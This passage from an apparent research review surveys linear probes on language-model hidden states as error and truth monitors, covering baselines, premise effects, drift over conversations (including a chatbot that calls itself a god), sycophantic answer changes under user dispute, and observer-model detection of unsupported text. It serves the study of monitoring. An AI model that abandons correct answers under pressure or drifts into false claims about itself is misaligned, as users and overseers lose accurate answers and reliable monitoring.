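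Much of the remaining signal also appears in the output. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. On the modified versions of ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, this average had AUROCs of 0.731, 0.755 and 0.738, slightly higher than the probe's in each case. Combining it with the hidden state changed the AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.030. The probe did clearly better than the average alone only on the long answers of Explain.

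### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared probes with a much stronger question encoder, an OpenAI model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers. Their probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Its direction runs from the average hidden state for questions the model will answer wrongly to the average for those it will answer correctly. They trained both methods on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

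On new questions from the same trivia set, the encoder beat the probe for five of the six models, for example by 0.852 to 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe scored 0.826 and the encoder 0.759. The probes did better than the encoder when the researchers applied both methods to other kinds of factual question without retraining. On questions about which country a city is in, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the encoder 0.66 to 0.71. On the birth years of notable people, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the encoder 0.58 to 0.72. On grade-school maths problems, neither method scored much above 0.60 for any model.

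Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that is absent from the wording of the question. Better transfer is some evidence for this, but a more general representation of difficulty would also transfer better. Their examples from Mistral 7B fit either explanation. Among the birth years Mistral got right, the probe gave the highest scores to those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Among the ones it got wrong, a high score went to A. A. Milne's, which was ten years too late. The score seems to follow fame, which is a fact about the person. It may also follow how much Mistral has stored about that person, but for famous people the two nearly always go together. Separating them requires a predictor that also has information about who is famous, such as another language model.

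### One model predicting another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The predictors take text as input rather than stored hidden states, but a model predicting its own correctness starts from the same weights that produced the answers, so it could draw on any signal those weights compute. The table gives their AUROCs.

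| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, with its response | Llama's success, with its response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did, even from the question alone. When the predictors were also given the response, Qwen's lead grew to 0.087, probably because Qwen answers more questions correctly (83.5% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama). Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It rated Mistral 7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral rated its own.

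A single Qwen3-8B predictor trained on the answers of eight models was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained for one model each, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It was also trained on eight times as many examples as each of them, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. In a version given the question and the chosen letter, withholding the name of the model under test lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applied across models.

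The 2022 comparison of two models by Kadavath and colleagues had a similar result overall, but the models' scores differed slightly between questions that only the first model could answer and questions that only the second could answer. A comparison over all questions could miss this difference.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why. They compare a self-probe, which predicts a model's correctness from its own hidden states, with external probes, which predict it from those of other chat models or an embedding model. All the probes read only the question. The researchers call any advantage of the self-probe over the best external probe a premium gap.

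The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Across all questions, self-probes, which use a model's own hidden states, had no general advantage over external probes, which use another model's. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predictions about the other models' answers. This suggests that Gemma's representations are better in general, not that they are specially linked to its own answers. In mathematics, external probes did as well as self-probes for all three models.

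The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Agreement this high could hide model-specific information, because one model's private information can substitute for the other's. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and are right or wrong together on 80% of questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether the second model is right would also predict the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.8, despite having no information about the first model.

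Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result. The table shows the premium gap in AUROC, averaged over layers, from a version of the analysis that adds the larger Qwen-3-32B.

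| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.014 | 0.000 |

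In the original comparison of the three smaller models, the gap on disagreements was statistically significant in all nine factual tests. When the external sources included the larger model, the gap was significant in seven. The paper reports an advantage of about 5%, which means that the self-probe covers about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. If the external probe scores 0.5, a self-probe with a 5% advantage scores 0.525.

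On the maths problems there was no advantage, even where the models disagreed. This may be because success on a factual question depends on which facts the particular model has stored, while any competent solver can tell how hard a maths problem is. Consistent with this, the gap on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, where other work has found that models retrieve facts about a subject.

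Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the hidden states for these lists kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH, a set of harder math problems. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems, the probes did no better than chance. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore comes from how the model responds to a name, regardless of what the question asks about it.

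Selecting questions by disagreement creates its own bias. The earlier probe that can tell perfectly whether the second model is right had an AUROC of 0.8 for the first model over all questions. On the disagreements its AUROC is 0, because the second model is right exactly when the first is wrong. A self-probe that read only difficulty might score about 0.5 on the same questions, so it would appear to have a large advantage without containing any private information about its own model. A premium gap on disagreements is still evidence that at least one of the two models carries model-specific information, but it doesn't show which one, and its size is hard to interpret.

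Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the disagreement questions are simply harder. They argue that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes lost more. That is a fair reply about difficulty, but the selection bias would also make external probes lose more. The bias may have been modest. Working back from the reported percentages for the three smaller models gives external probe scores of roughly 0.48 to 0.56 on the disagreements, so the selection did not push them far below chance. The self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, so they would be nearly useless to a monitor on the questions that reveal their advantage.

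Researchers could get a cleaner test by choosing questions on which the target model disagrees with a third model. The external model would then play no part in the selection, although the target still would. Alternatively, they could keep all the questions, train a probe on the external model's hidden states, and measure how much adding the target's hidden states improves the probe's predictions.

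### Clues in the visible answer

A probe that reads a finished answer can also pick up its length, format and wording. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much of a probe's apparent success these visible features could explain. They gave small Qwen3 models the premises of logical arguments and asked them to write the conclusions. Probes on the models' hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. They then trained a simple classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete.

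The result depended partly on how the answers were labelled. With labels from an automatic keyword-matching rule, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.870 in transfer tests and the hidden states reached 0.856. Such a rule favours answers that share words with the reference, and longer, complete answers share more words. Any hidden state that encodes length can therefore predict the label, whether or not it contains information about logic. A transfer test does not remove this false signal, because the keyword rule behaves the same way on new data.

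When two stronger language models judged the conclusions instead, the share counted as correct under a strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features scored 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818 under this standard, compared with 0.970 and 0.837 under a more lenient one. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the scores. Before the model had written anything, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed every probe in transfer.

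These models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the error was visible in the form of the answer. The ten features would be much less useful for the Eiffel Tower example, where "1889", "1899" and "1925" have the same length and format. Villuri and colleagues accept that hidden states may still hold information about a written answer, but argue that the usual experiment cannot show that they do. In their main experiment, models therefore give one-word verdicts on arguments with exact labels.

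Similar problems occur in longer reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a simple rule based on length. In a pooled test, the length rule scored higher in all 20 runs. The grading also marked "true" as wrong on some questions where the reference answer was "yes", and the probes were trained on those labels.

Hidden states can still add information to a thorough reading of the text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* measured their gain over a baseline that used the prompt, the chosen answer, token scores and agreement among samples. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B usually explained its choice, but the original baseline did not include that explanation. Adding the full response to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent gain had come from the visible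 text. The remaining gain was still statistically significant, though a better reader of the text might reduce it further. For Qwen2.5-7B, which usually returned only a letter, the gain barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes every clue that comes from the question. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT's answers to synthetic logic questions. For each question, the model sampled four answers, each judging whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is left open by them. A truth-table program supplied the correct label.

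Where to stop reading mattered. Earlier versions of the study used all the text before the line marked as the final answer, but in 56% of the usable answers to one set of questions, that text already stated the correct conclusion. In the newer test, Kirin read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

The hidden states' large lead over log-probabilities on the first set of questions depended on the baseline having no measure of difficulty. For the second set, which had 1,164 questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, including the number of reasoning steps required and which option was correct. The baseline then had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109,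 so the hidden states may have added a little across questions, or nothing.

The difference between the probe and the baseline was clearer when comparing answers to the same question. The probe succeeded on 74% of 73 pairs (confidence interval 64% to 83%). The baseline succeeded on 52%, close to the 50% expected when a predictor has almost no way to tell the two answers apart.

The signal may reflect how early an answer reaches its conclusion more than whether its logic is sound. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens matched the probe, ranking 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758 across questions and this kind of classifier scored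 0.641, but a fine-tuned language model reading the same text scored 0.770.

The result has not clearly held up elsewhere either. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school maths problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related Ouro model. Both confidence intervals include 50%. Kirin used the second model's first 32 tokens, which often continued the list of options and contained little reasoning, so the probe may have had little to detect in that test.

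### What each control removes

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation and leaves others open. For example, comparing answers to the same question does not control for differences in their wording, and comparing against a strong text baseline does not test whether another model could have made the same prediction.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Published claims that have passed |
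|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from a question encoder or simple prompt features | Topic, format and obvious difficulty | Difficulty that takes knowledge to recognise, and all features of the answer | Probes of Seo and colleagues, by 0.06 to 0.18; probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues on new factual topics, but on the original trivia only for the 70B model |
| Predict from another language model | Difficulty that a comparable model can recognise | Differences in general ability between the models | Self-probes of Ashuach and colleagues on factual disagreements, with a small gap and a possible selection bias; none in mathematics |
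| Compare answers to the same question | Every feature of the question | Length, wording and plausibility of the answers | Hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' study; the logic result of Kirin, but not the maths result |
| Predict from the visible answer | Length, format and any wording the predictor can use | Clues in the text that the predictor misses | The multiple-choice gains in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*; not the written conclusions in Villuri and colleagues |
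| Combine the prompt, answer, output probabilities and agreement among samples | Everything these sources predict together | Information that the combined predictor fails to extract | *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, by 0.03 to 0.04 on multiple-choice questions and 0.002 to 0.004 on identifiers |
| Replace keyword labels with careful judgements | Signals that the grading rule creates | Real clues in the question and answer | Probes of Villuri and colleagues at 4 billion parameters, which still scored 0.82 to 0.84 but did worse than the visible text |

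## Probes for agreement with the prompt: premises, conversations and source documents

None of these controls separates truth in the world from agreement with the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower example, a signal that tracks real-world truth should indicate that the answer "1899" is false, while one that tracks agreement with the misprinted passage should indicate that it is true. To distinguish them, researchers put different text before a statement and check whether the probe's output changes.

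### Adding a premise

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is that December falls in winter in New York, and the hypothesis is that New York's days are shortest in December. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers can affirm or deny a premise without rewording it. The probe reads the model's hidden state at the full stop after the hypothesis's label. These science pairs concern facts that a model may have learned in training. A second set describes photographs that the model can't see, so a premise such as "four children are playing in some water" is its main evidence that the children are wet.

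Let $p(h)$ be the probe's output for a hypothesis on its own and $p(h; q^+)$ its output after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is the difference:

$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h).$$

A probe that ignored the context would have a premise effect of zero, and its output could represent what Schouten and colleagues call a prior belief, one the model holds regardless of the prompt. In a conditional belief, the model treats the prompt as true, so affirming a supporting premise should raise the probe's output and denying it should not. In a marginal belief, the model uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true, so affirming or denying it should not change the output.

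Four error scores measure departures from these patterns, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|PE|},$$

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)|}{|PE|}.$$

Here $\tilde q$ is a corrupted premise, with its letters replaced by random characters. $q'$ is an unrelated premise, and $q^-$ is the original premise with a denial. The first two scores should be zero, since neither a corrupted premise nor an unrelated one bears on the hypothesis. $E_3$ is zero for a conditional belief, and $E_4$ is zero for a marginal one. If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, the premise effect should be negative, so dividing by it reverses the expected direction in $E_3$.

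Suppose the output is 0.5 for a hypothesis alone, 0.8 after the affirmed premise, 0.6 after the denied premise and 0.65 after an unrelated one. The premise effect is 0.3, so $E_2 = 0.5$, $E_3 \approx 0.33$ and $E_4 \approx 0.67$. For any single hypothesis, $E_3$ and $E_4$ sum to at least 1 because they penalise opposite behaviours.

The table gives results from the 2024 version for logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer (between layers 15 and 21 of 32). The middle columns show the probes' average outputs. Without a premise, the outputs averaged about 0.5 over all hypotheses.

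| Data and probe training | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied | $E_1$ (corrupted) | $E_2$ (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
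| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Relevant premises shifted the probes' average output the right way, even when the probes were trained on examples without premises. A direction learned from bare statements therefore also responds to the text before a statement. The researchers found no layer where a probe judged hypotheses better than chance but ignored the premises, so these models had no obvious place to measure what the model represents as true independently of the prompt.

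The last two columns are more troubling because random characters or an unrelated sentence moved the output of probes trained without premises about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error on the science pairs but did not remove it. Both scores measure only the size of the change, not its direction, so they include noise that would cancel out when averaged over many statements, while the effect of relevant premises would remain. But a monitor usually has only one answer to judge, so it can't average the noise away. If a probe's output drops from 0.8 to 0.6 when a document is added to the prompt, the document may contradict the answer, or it may only have changed the context. Comparing the drop with the effect of an irrelevant document would help distinguish these explanations.

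A probe can also respond too little when the prompt denies a premise. For the photographs, a probe trained with premises gave entailed hypotheses an average score of 0.90 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.81 when it called the premise incorrect. A marginal belief would be the same in both cases, but the model has no access to the picture and so has little basis for its own estimate of the premise. The probe seems to respond largely to whether the two sentences describe similar scenes, and much less to whether the prompt calls the first one correct.

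Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the later layers of the tuned version, the probe's output depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. This is closer to a conditional belief, and it suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

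These results show that the direction responds to premises, but not whether a premise's position along it affects the hypothesis. To test that, the researchers took premises in Llama-2-13B and, at layers 8 to 14, shifted the hidden states at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the following full stop. They shifted these states along the truth direction by the distance between the average true and average false statement, then applied the same probe to the hypothesis. Pushing an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probe's output for hypotheses it entailed, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised it for hypotheses it contradicted. The model therefore carries forward some of what it represents about the premise to the hypothesis. The experiment measured only the probe's output, so it does not show how much the change would affect what the model writes.

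The direction can also change with the context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in another. They took the difference between the hidden states just before the true and the false completion, then measured the angle between the vectors they got with and without a relevant passage. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones, but never identical. Passages that conflicted with what a model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Because the researchers read the states before the model wrote its completion, the vector may partly encode which completion the model is about to write.

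A probe fitted in one setting may miss the most useful direction in another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions for factual statements appear in earlier layers than those for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge correctness changed the directions and how well probes transferred.

### Over a conversation

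A premise is one sentence, while a conversation can supply many that all push the same way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B from turn to turn. They put yes-or-no questions to the model at different points in a conversation and placed both "Yes" and "No" in its turn as prefills. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one, the factuality margin is

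$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall. A question adds 3 to the margin if its factual answer scores 2 and its non-factual answer scores −1. If those scores change to −1 and 1 later in the conversation, the question subtracts 2 instead.

The researchers first trained the probe with no conversation. They then told the model it was "opposite day", gave it two examples of reversed answers, and tested the probe. The margin became negative, even for basic science questions. This probe could have been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. For the main experiments, they therefore trained a more robust probe that also had to identify factual answers on opposite day.

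They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly stable, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. On these questions, the probe now rated the answers it had originally classed as non-factual as more factual than their opposites.

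This stability on general questions helps rule out the explanation that a long conversation simply breaks the probe. The direction still separated answers about sound in a vacuum after answers about chakras had switched sides. The model's own accuracy changed in the same way, falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A monitor using this probe would therefore have been least reliable on the questions the model had started to get wrong.

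The flip occurred in conversations Gemma had not written, and results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the conversation assigns to the model, without a lasting change in what it knows. Consistent with this, when the user in the chakra conversation asked for a review and the reply criticised the earlier answers, the margin moved partway back but did not become positive.

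The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic. The label "factual" is also debatable for some consciousness questions, because it treats a model's denial of subjective experience as the correct answer. This problem applies less to the chakra conversation, which gave the same result. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker flip, and the 4B model showed little change, so the effect might be larger still in models bigger than those studied.

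Ordinary disagreement can also change what a probe measures. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged to the model's next answer. Between the two answers, the user asked again, agreed, or disputed the first answer and suggested another. The table gives the AUROCs of four signals for Qwen2.5-7B when the user called the first answer wrong and suggested a plausible but incorrect alternative. The probe's scores are for questions outside its training folds.

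| Signal | First answer | After the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The dispute removed most of the probe's advantage over guessing, but P(True), the probability the model gives when asked directly whether its answer is true, ranked answers as well as before. The model evidently still had information about which answers were right, but the frozen probe no longer read it well.

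Tran argues that on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps. When the user just asked again, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.32 on answers that were wrong both times. It also rose when a correct suggestion led the model to fix its answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. In 67 cases, the model repeated its wrong answer word for word and the probe's output still rose.

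The loss of accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B is clearer than its cause, and persistence is only one possible explanation. Wrong answers start with low scores and right answers with high ones, so a probe whose scores drifted towards the middle in a longer conversation would also score wrong answers higher and right answers lower. On held-out questions, the pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and to a lesser extent in Llama-3-8B, but not reliably in four other models. Tran noticed it after the experiment, having registered two different hypotheses beforehand, one of which failed while the other was inconclusive.

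The content of the user's objection also mattered more than the objection itself. Qwen2.5-7B first got 81 questions wrong. Asking again fixed none of them, while calling the answer wrong and supplying the correct one fixed 65. Objecting without offering another answer fixed 12 but turned 71 correct answers into wrong ones. An answer that changes after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the model had detected an error.

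### Answers that should rest on a document

In these experiments, following the context was often a failure, but it is the goal when a model summarises an article or answers from retrieved documents. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, therefore aim to decode what the prompt states. For example, their probes should recover the proposition that Greg works as a nurse from "Greg is a nurse", whether or not Greg exists.

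Detecting an unsupported answer also requires comparing the answer with the source. CH-Wang and colleagues studied this in 2023 with labels for individual words. Annotators marked the shortest spans that would have to change for each response to agree with its source, and a token counted as an error if at least two of three annotators had marked it. Even people found this difficult, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether a response contained any error was between 0.39 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

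The researchers trained 80 probes on Llama-2-13B, one for each attention and MLP sublayer in its 40 layers. The simplest version classified each token from its own hidden state. Another took a weighted average over the response so far, with learned weights for each token, and a combined version merged the predictions from all sublayers. Probes at layer 4 reached 95% of peak performance, and single-layer scores generally peaked between layers 10 and 20. At every layer, the probes detected additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts more easily than direct contradictions.

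The table gives F1 scores for detecting responses with errors. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain an error with the share of erroneous responses that the method flags. It tends to be higher where errors are common, so for comparison the first column of scores shows the result of flagging responses at random, at the rate that gives the highest F1.

| Task | Random flagging | Log-probability | Best other method | Probe, natural errors | Probe, edited errors |
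|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The last two columns both cover errors that Llama-2-13B made by itself and differ only in the probes' training data. The edited errors came from altering human-written summaries or, for the other two tasks, from altering the source so that a human-written response no longer matched it. Probes trained on edited errors scored 0.86 to 0.99 on other edited errors, but on the model's own errors they did no better than random flagging for restaurant descriptions and only slightly better for dialogue. A probe trained on the model's own errors in summaries scored just 0.17 on edited ones.

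A detector can therefore look nearly perfect on artificial errors but be of little use on real ones. Supplied falsehoods cause the same problem for truth probes. The probes trained by CH-Wang and colleagues also transferred poorly between the three tasks. Each may have learned clues specific to its dataset, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether all three tasks share any signal of unsupported text.

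### A different model as the reader

The probes of CH-Wang and colleagues also worked on the hidden states of Llama 2 models that had not written the responses. Later studies turned this into a method in which a separate model, the observer, reads the source and the response without writing anything, and a probe reads the observer's hidden states.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 models as observers and probed their activations at the final full stop of the response. For two collections of news articles, OpenAI models wrote sentences that either kept to the article or added a made-up detail. The probes detected the additions with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. A third collection, ContraTales, contains short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one; for example, a character described as bald goes for a haircut. The probe scored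 0.75 on these stories, and up to 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter observer. The 0.75 is modest, because flagging every story would score 0.67 if half of them contain a contradiction.

The near-perfect scores on news probably overstate how well the method would detect natural errors. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may detect traces that a language model leaves when told to invent details. Contradictions in the stories depend more on logic and less on new names or numbers, which would explain the lower scores on stories.

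The probe may also be detecting repetition. When the researchers ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it scored as most "supported" consistently contained repeated phrases or quotations. They then steered Gemma-2-2B along the corresponding direction while it summarised news. Steering towards "unsupported" raised the share of summaries with unsupported content to 86% and cut the share with heavy repetition to below 5%. When they steered towards "supported", 35% of summaries had unsupported content and 84% were repetitive. Repetition is a sensible clue, since a summary that copies its source will agree with it. But because steering also changes how repetitive the summaries are, the direction may measure how new the text is more than whether the source supports it.

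The tests also don't fully support the word "single" in the title. The researchers trained a probe on one news collection and applied it to the other with little loss, but they trained and tested the ContraTales probe on ContraTales itself. Invented details and logical contradictions could therefore correspond to different directions.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested the method on natural errors. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses from six language models to the same source texts, with human annotations of unsupported spans. They trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700 others. For each response, they averaged the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a layer near the middle. The AUROC with Qwen2.5-3B as the observer was 0.879, nearly as high as the 0.894 with the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

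One probe covered responses from all six writer models, including two closed models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. The table compares its results, using the 14-billion-parameter observer, with those of LettuceDetect, a smaller model fine-tuned to mark unsupported words.

| Writer | Responses with unsupported content | LettuceDetect AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
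| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| **Average of the six** | | 0.826 | 0.857 |

The six models that wrote the evaluation responses also wrote training examples, so the probe might have learned patterns specific to each model. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained it with one model left out at a time. In one version, they also removed every source text that appeared in the evaluation from the training data, because the other five models had responded to the same texts. The average AUROC fell by only 0.003, and across all the versions, leaving out a model lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so this test is weaker evidence of how the probe would perform on responses from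 current systems, which may make subtler errors.

Part of the overall AUROC of 0.894 comes from differences between tasks, just as differences in question difficulty can raise the score of a correctness probe. The test set has equal numbers of responses from three task types, but the share with unsupported content ranges from 17.8% to 64.3%. A predictor given only the task type would score about 0.73. Within each type, the probe averaged 0.859, which is a better estimate of how well it distinguishes responses with unsupported content from those without. Response length explains little of the result, since comparing only responses of similar length lowered the overall AUROC to 0.881.

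The position of the signal also suggests that the observer responds to the answer. In a preliminary test on 5,000 training responses, probes at the last token before the response scored about 0.52, while probes on an average over the response scored 0.73 to 0.80. The 0.52 is surprisingly low, though, because the type of task is visible in the prompt. The low score makes sense if most of the responses came from one type of task, but in that case it is weak evidence about question-side information in the full test.

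An observer's hidden states contained more usable information about errors than its direct answers did. When the researchers prompted the same four observers to judge whether any part of a response lacked support, the probability of "yes" had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The comparison favors the probes, which had thousands of labelled examples, while the observers had one untuned prompt and no examples. Still, this is another case where a model's hidden states contain readable information that its direct answers leave out.

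Observers succeed with only the source and the response, so what they detect must be available to a capable reader of the text. If a probe on the writer's own hidden states detects the same conflict equally well, that is no evidence that the writer has private access to its own mistakes. The writer may also compute the signal, but by reading the text as it would read someone else's. On factual questions where two models disagreed, however, self-probes had a small advantage over external ones.

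Results from observer models do not completely rule out a signal available only to the model that wrote the text. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe any writer's own hidden states, so their results cannot show how much an observer misses. CH-Wang and colleagues included the writer in their comparison, but all three models belonged to the Llama 2 family, and each probe used one model's states at a time. A probe that used the writer's and an observer's states together would be a more direct test.

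## Logic tests with exact labels

Tests of agreement with a document depend on human annotators, who often disagree about whether a response contains an error. In logic, rules determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so a researcher who builds an argument from a known proof also knows the correct verdict. The model can give its verdict in one word, so a probe cannot rely on differences in length or format. A false conclusion can also use the same words as the true one in a different order.

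In these tests, the researcher supplies the conclusion and the model writes only a one-word verdict on it. The tests can show whether a model has information that its verdict doesn't reflect, but they can't show that it would detect a faulty conclusion of its own, because its own mistakes may differ from the supplied ones.

Even with exact labels, a probe can also learn differences in format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning task with 100% accuracy. A comparison with shuffled labels confirmed that this result was not due to chance, but the formats of the tasks explained all of it. Shuffling labels breaks their link with both format and reasoning, so it can't show which of the two a probe has learned. True and false cases therefore need the same format.

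### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues, whose audit of freely written conclusions found that visible features did as well as probes, designed their main experiment to meet this requirement. They took their arguments from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which expresses the same logical structure in different topics, such as weather, education and sports. They used 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each in 20 topics, for a total of 600 sets of premises. Given the premises and a candidate conclusion, the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows.

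Each set of premises appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single edit. In 527 of the 600 foils, the edit reverses a statement, for example by adding "not". Another 46 replace something with the wrong item from the premises, and 27 swap two parts of the sentence. In one swap, a true conclusion that an application builds successfully and a module passes its tests becomes a foil in which the module builds and the application passes. A language model wrote these 600 foils, so the researchers added 503 more generated by fixed rules.

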